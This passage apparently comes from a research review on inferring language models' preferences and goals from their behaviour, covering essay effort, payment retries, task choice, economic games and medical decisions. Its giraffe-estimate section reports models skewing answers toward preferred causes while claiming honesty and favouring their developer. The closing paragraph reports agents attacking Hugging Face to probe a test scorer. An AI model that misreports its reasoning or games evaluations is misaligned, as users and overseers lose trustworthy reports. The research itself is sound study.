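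Zhou and Ackerman considered several other explanations. Asking the models for effort improved their work, so they were not already doing their best. A larger gap between the utilities of the two outcomes did not lead to a larger difference in quality. Letting the models reason before they wrote an essay made no difference either. The researchers conclude that preferences measured this way do not motivate models the way similar preferences would motivate people, and so are not necessarily a safety concern even when they seem misaligned. They add that they did not test the latest frontier models, and that unmeasured preferences might still affect behaviour.

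### Persistence and the choice of tasks

When Betley and colleagues measured persistence instead of quality, they found that who benefits can matter. In an exploratory experiment, they asked three models to send a small amount of bitcoin to a named recipient, using a payment tool that always returned an error. They counted how many times each model tried before giving up, excluding cases where it refused to send the money. All three made more attempts for some recipients than for others.

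The models also rated how much they would like each recipient to get a donation. The correlation between these ratings and the number of attempts was 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Squaring these correlations shows that the ratings account for between 18 and 38 per cent of the variation in the number of attempts, depending on the model. There were fewer than 20 recipients, so the lowest correlation could be due to chance.

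Claude and Gemini tried hardest when they could choose the recipient themselves. They made fewer attempts when the researchers assigned them the same recipients, so how much they liked the recipient cannot fully explain their effort. When Gemini could choose, it was still trying in 68 per cent of cases when the researchers stopped it after 300 turns, by which time it had made about 149 attempts. An observer who knew only how much Gemini liked each recipient would not have predicted this persistence.

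The payment experiment does not contradict Zhou and Ackerman's result, because a model can vary how often it retries a payment without varying how well it writes. The models may also have been reluctant to help some recipients without being especially eager to help the others. All three refused to send money to a "Hamas-linked Charity", and GPT-5.5 refused nearly every request to pay an American political party or campaign. A milder reluctance could lead a model to accept a request but give up early. The harmful outcomes in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment may have caused a similar reluctance.

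Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start on the one they chose. They consider this a better test than a choice between two descriptions, because the model has to act on its choice. In one experiment, the model could do either a shorter or a longer version of the same task, such as sorting 10 or 20 words alphabetically or writing 10 or 20 crossword clues. For a given length of output, models chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative. This difference was larger in more capable models.

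In another experiment, Wang and colleagues used 180 questions that people had asked on Quora and constructed 20 more. To do so, they let models write about anything, then worked backwards to questions that would produce similar answers. Nearly every model preferred these "leisure" questions to all the others, so what models write about when given free choice predicts which questions they choose to answer. Some of this preference may be for how the questions were written, since the models also preferred well-written questions and people had written the ones from Quora.

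The gap between a model's most and least preferred types of question was usually more than 600 Elo points, so it would choose the type it preferred about 97 per cent of the time. Models strongly avoided questions to which the honest answer would be unwelcome. Different models also had similar preferences, with a typical correlation of 0.79 between two models' rankings of the question types, so someone who had studied one model could make a good guess about another's preferences. The correlations were lower, at about 0.5 to 0.6, for choices between tasks from different occupations.

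### From assigned goals to strategic play

Researchers can also tell a model what to want, rather than find out what it prefers as in these studies, and see how well that goal predicts its choices. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) wrote 24 personas, instructions describing what the model should care about. They gave these to three fairly small models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, and had the models play three games.

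In each game, the model plays up to five rounds with a partner that follows a fixed rule, and the prompt includes that rule. Both players receive 10 tokens per round.

- **Public goods game.** The players decide how much to contribute to a common project. Each token contributed returns less than one token to the player who gave it, but more than one token to the two players together.
- **Collective-risk dilemma.** If the players together contribute too little, they may lose part of what they kept.
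- **Common-pool resource dilemma.** The players draw on a shared stock that renews itself but collapses if they take too much.

The players' choices also help or harm the environment, which the researchers score separately from the money. Apart from the choice of unit, the utility of a result is

*m* × [(1 − *a*) × own money + *a* × partner's money] − *q* × gap + *e* × environment

where "gap" is the difference between the two players' money. The weights *m*, *q* and *e* determine how much the model cares about money, equality and the environment, and their sizes add up to 1. A negative *q* describes a model that likes inequality. The altruism parameter *a* is the share of *m* that goes to the partner's money.

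Suppose each token contributed in the public goods game returns 0.6 tokens to each player. Contributing one token then costs the giver 0.4 tokens and gives the partner 0.6. If the model's goal depends only on money, it should contribute everything when *a* is above 0.4 and nothing when *a* is below it. An observer who knew *a* could predict the contribution exactly, as long as the model always chose the best action for its goal.

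Because models do not always choose the best action, Abels and colleagues also estimate five parameters that describe how a model turns its values into choices.

| Parameter | What it describes |
|---|---|
| Precision | How reliably the model picks better actions, as in the Boltzmann rule |
| Discounting | How much less it values later consequences |
| One-step planning | How often it considers only the current round |
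| Repetition | How strongly it tends to repeat or avoid its previous action |
| Lapses | How often it chooses at random, regardless of value |

If ω is the probability of one-step planning and ε is the probability of a lapse, the probability of an action is

(1 − ε) × [(1 − ω) × P(far-sighted) + ω × P(one-step)] + ε ÷ 11

The last term divides the lapses equally among the 11 possible actions, the whole numbers from 0 to 10. Precision and repetition affect both probabilities in the square brackets, while discounting affects only the far-sighted one. Suppose a model would take the maximum from the shared stock with probability 0.1 if it planned for all the remaining rounds, and 0.8 if it planned only for the current one. If ω is 0.3 and ε is 0.11, it takes the maximum with probability 0.89 × (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8) + 0.01, or about 0.29.

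Without these parameters, an observer might see the model take too much and conclude that it was selfish, when it had only failed to look ahead. Estimating them together with the model's goals makes that mistake less likely. But Abels and colleagues acknowledge that the same behaviour may still fit more than one combination of goals and ways of choosing, which is the usual difficulty with inferring goals from behaviour.

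The models broadly followed their personas. The correlation between the assigned weights and those estimated from the models' choices was 0.92 in the collective-risk dilemma, 0.89 in the public goods game and 0.87 in the common-pool dilemma. Smaller differences between personas often did not show up in the estimates. The average weight on money estimated from the games was 0.47 when the assigned weight was one third and 0.48 when it was one half.

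The same instruction could also have different effects in different games. When the persona cared only about the environment, the estimated weight on the environment was 0.99 in the collective-risk dilemma but only 0.42 in the common-pool dilemma.

To test how well the assigned goals alone predict choices, Abels and colleagues set aside some scenarios and predicted what the language models would do in them. For one set of predictions, they assumed that a language model had exactly the goal in its persona and pursued it optimally. These predictions were generally worse than those of the full model, for which they used the other scenarios to estimate both the language model's values and its ways of choosing. Keeping the assigned goals but estimating the ways of choosing narrowed the difference. In every game, however, the full model still did significantly better on all six measures, including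 how often it correctly predicted the exact action.

Estimating the values while assuming optimal play also gave worse predictions than estimating both. So an observer who knew what a user had told the model to want would have useful information, but could predict its moves better by watching it play.

The researchers also used all the parameters estimated from one game, without adjusting them, to predict the model's choices in another. In most cases, this predicted the exact action at least as well as assuming that the model optimally pursued its assigned goal, even though the prediction did not use the persona. The exceptions were Qwen's choices in the common-pool dilemma and, when the parameters came from that dilemma, Muse's choices in the public goods game. Parameters from the collective-risk dilemma gave the best predictions of choices in the other two games.

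This comparison does not show how much of the success came from the values, because the researchers transferred the values and the ways of choosing together. But the values they estimated for each persona were similar across games. Estimates from one game generally matched those from another about as well as they matched the weights the persona was meant to have, and sometimes better.

Questionnaires were less useful. Abels and colleagues gave the models 15 sets of choices, most based on tests that economists and psychologists use to measure altruism and concern for the environment in people. Without a persona, all three models gave their partner's money about as much weight as their own in these tests, but almost none in the games. Predictions based on the tests underestimated how much money the models would win for themselves, even in the final round, when there were no later rounds to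 plan for.

One possible reason is that the partner in the games follows a fixed rule, and a model may give less weight to the interests of such a partner than to those of the recipient described in a questionnaire. The study also used only one wording for each persona and game, so different wordings might have changed the results.

### What models say about their own goals

If a model could accurately describe its own goals, observers would not have to infer them from its choices. Yamin, Tang and colleagues tested this with medical decisions in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026). They gave four models, including two versions of GPT-5, information about a patient and asked how likely the patient was to have a certain disease. In a separate request, they asked each model to diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer the decision.

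The researchers asked for the probability separately, which let them distinguish a model's beliefs from its preferences. A model that diagnoses a disease on weak evidence may treat missing it as very bad, or may assign it a high probability. Using the model's stated probability, the researchers found the penalties for a missed disease, a false alarm and a deferral that best explained its decisions. They then asked the model what penalties it would use and compared the two sets.

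Suppose a model estimates that a patient has a 0.3 chance of being ill. Its decisions suggest that it treats a missed disease as five times as bad as a false alarm, but in its stated preferences the two are equally bad.

| | Expected cost of diagnosing the disease | Expected cost of ruling it out |
|---|---|---|
| Revealed costs: missed disease 5, false alarm 1 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Stated costs: missed disease 1, false alarm 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

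If deferring is worse than any of these, the model's revealed preferences predict that it will diagnose the disease, while its stated preferences predict that it will rule the disease out.

Yamin and colleagues found that the models' decisions were fairly consistent with a single set of costs. All the models had difficulty describing those costs accurately, and the revealed costs predicted their decisions substantially better than the stated ones. The models also had difficulty adopting a different set of costs when prompted to. An observer who asks a model about its goal, or gives it one, may therefore predict its behaviour wrongly.

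A model's account of its reasons can be wrong even while it is making the decision. Betley and colleagues asked models to estimate how many spots all living giraffes have in total. The user said they would donate to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. In one case, where an estimate below 40 million would help the good cause, Claude Opus 4.6 first calculated 54 million, then revised its assumptions several times and ended with 36 million. A summary of its reasoning repeatedly included the claim that it was giving its honest estimate whatever the consequences. In another case, a Qwen model wrote in its reasoning that it should aim for a number that would help the good cause.

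An observer who knew that Claude preferred good causes would have predicted which way its estimate would move, while one who believed Claude's own account would have expected no change. Betley and colleagues do not claim that a model acts on such a preference in every context. They found, for example, that Claude models gave a lower probability of an AI bubble bursting when the user was considering an investment in Anthropic, which develops Claude, than when the user was considering one in OpenAI. GPT models showed no such preference for OpenAI.

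The way researchers measure preferences also affects the results. Abels and colleagues cite several studies in which a model's choices changed with the order of the options, the persona or the presentation of the task. In one of these, Pranav Mahajan and colleagues studied how the method of asking affects the gap between stated and revealed preferences. A large gap may therefore be partly due to how the researchers asked.

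### Weak goals or poor measures

Zhou and Ackerman's result could mean that models do not really want the outcomes they choose, or that the quality of a piece of writing is a poor measure of what a model wants. Suppose that trying harder would raise a writer's chance of winning a prize from 0.3 to 0.4. This adds 10 to the writer's expected utility if the writer values the prize at 100, and 1 if the writer values it at 10. Trying harder is worthwhile only if this gain exceeds the disutility of the effort.

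| Cost of trying harder | Large prize | Small prize |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Tries harder | Tries harder |
| 5 | Tries harder | Does not |
| 20 | Does not | Does not |

The writer's work for the two prizes differs only if the cost is between 1 and 10. At any other cost, a comparison would show no difference, even though the writer strongly prefers the large prize. A writer who did not believe in the competition would not try harder for either prize. The same could happen with a model, which may realise that it is in an experiment.

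Other results from the same study make some of these explanations less likely. If effort had no downside for the models, they should have written better when a preferred outcome was at stake than when nothing was, but they did not. If the downside were large, asking them for effort should not have worked so well. The models also wrote worse when winning would fund something harmful, so they could connect the prize with their work in at least some cases. However, Zhou and Ackerman had chosen harmful causes that training had probably taught the models to avoid.

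The results would also make sense if the models mainly wanted to do what the user asked. Such a model would work harder when asked to and ignore the prize. Slama and colleagues similarly suggest that, in their own results, training models to be helpful may outweigh their preferences about who benefits. On this view, the models have a strong goal, but questions about charities or countries do not measure it. Slama and colleagues also suggest that the preferences may just be associations learned in training, which could produce consistent rankings without much effect on behaviour.

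These explanations lead to different predictions. If helpfulness is suppressing the preferences, they should have more effect when a request leaves the model free to decide, or when a model has had less training in helpfulness. If the preferences are only associations, they may continue to have little effect, although Slama and colleagues think the effects might grow in larger models. Researchers could also combine existing experiments, for example by using Zhou and Ackerman's outcomes in the payment task. Writing quality would seem to be the wrong measure if models retried more often for the outcomes they preferred, and the preferences would seem weak if they did not.

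The games provide a clearer case of a poor measure, because the questionnaires missed a pattern in the models' behaviour. The values that Abels and colleagues inferred from one game resembled those they inferred from another, but someone with only the questionnaires might have concluded that the models' values do not predict their behaviour. The pattern may still be partly a habit of playing such games in a certain way, and the study cannot show whether it would extend to a different kind of task.

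A good measure of one preference may also be irrelevant to what an agent does. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that the agents which attacked Hugging Face in July seemed mainly to want to understand how their test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. A utility function fitted to choices between charities, countries and policies would not have included that goal, even if it accurately predicted the agents' other choices.
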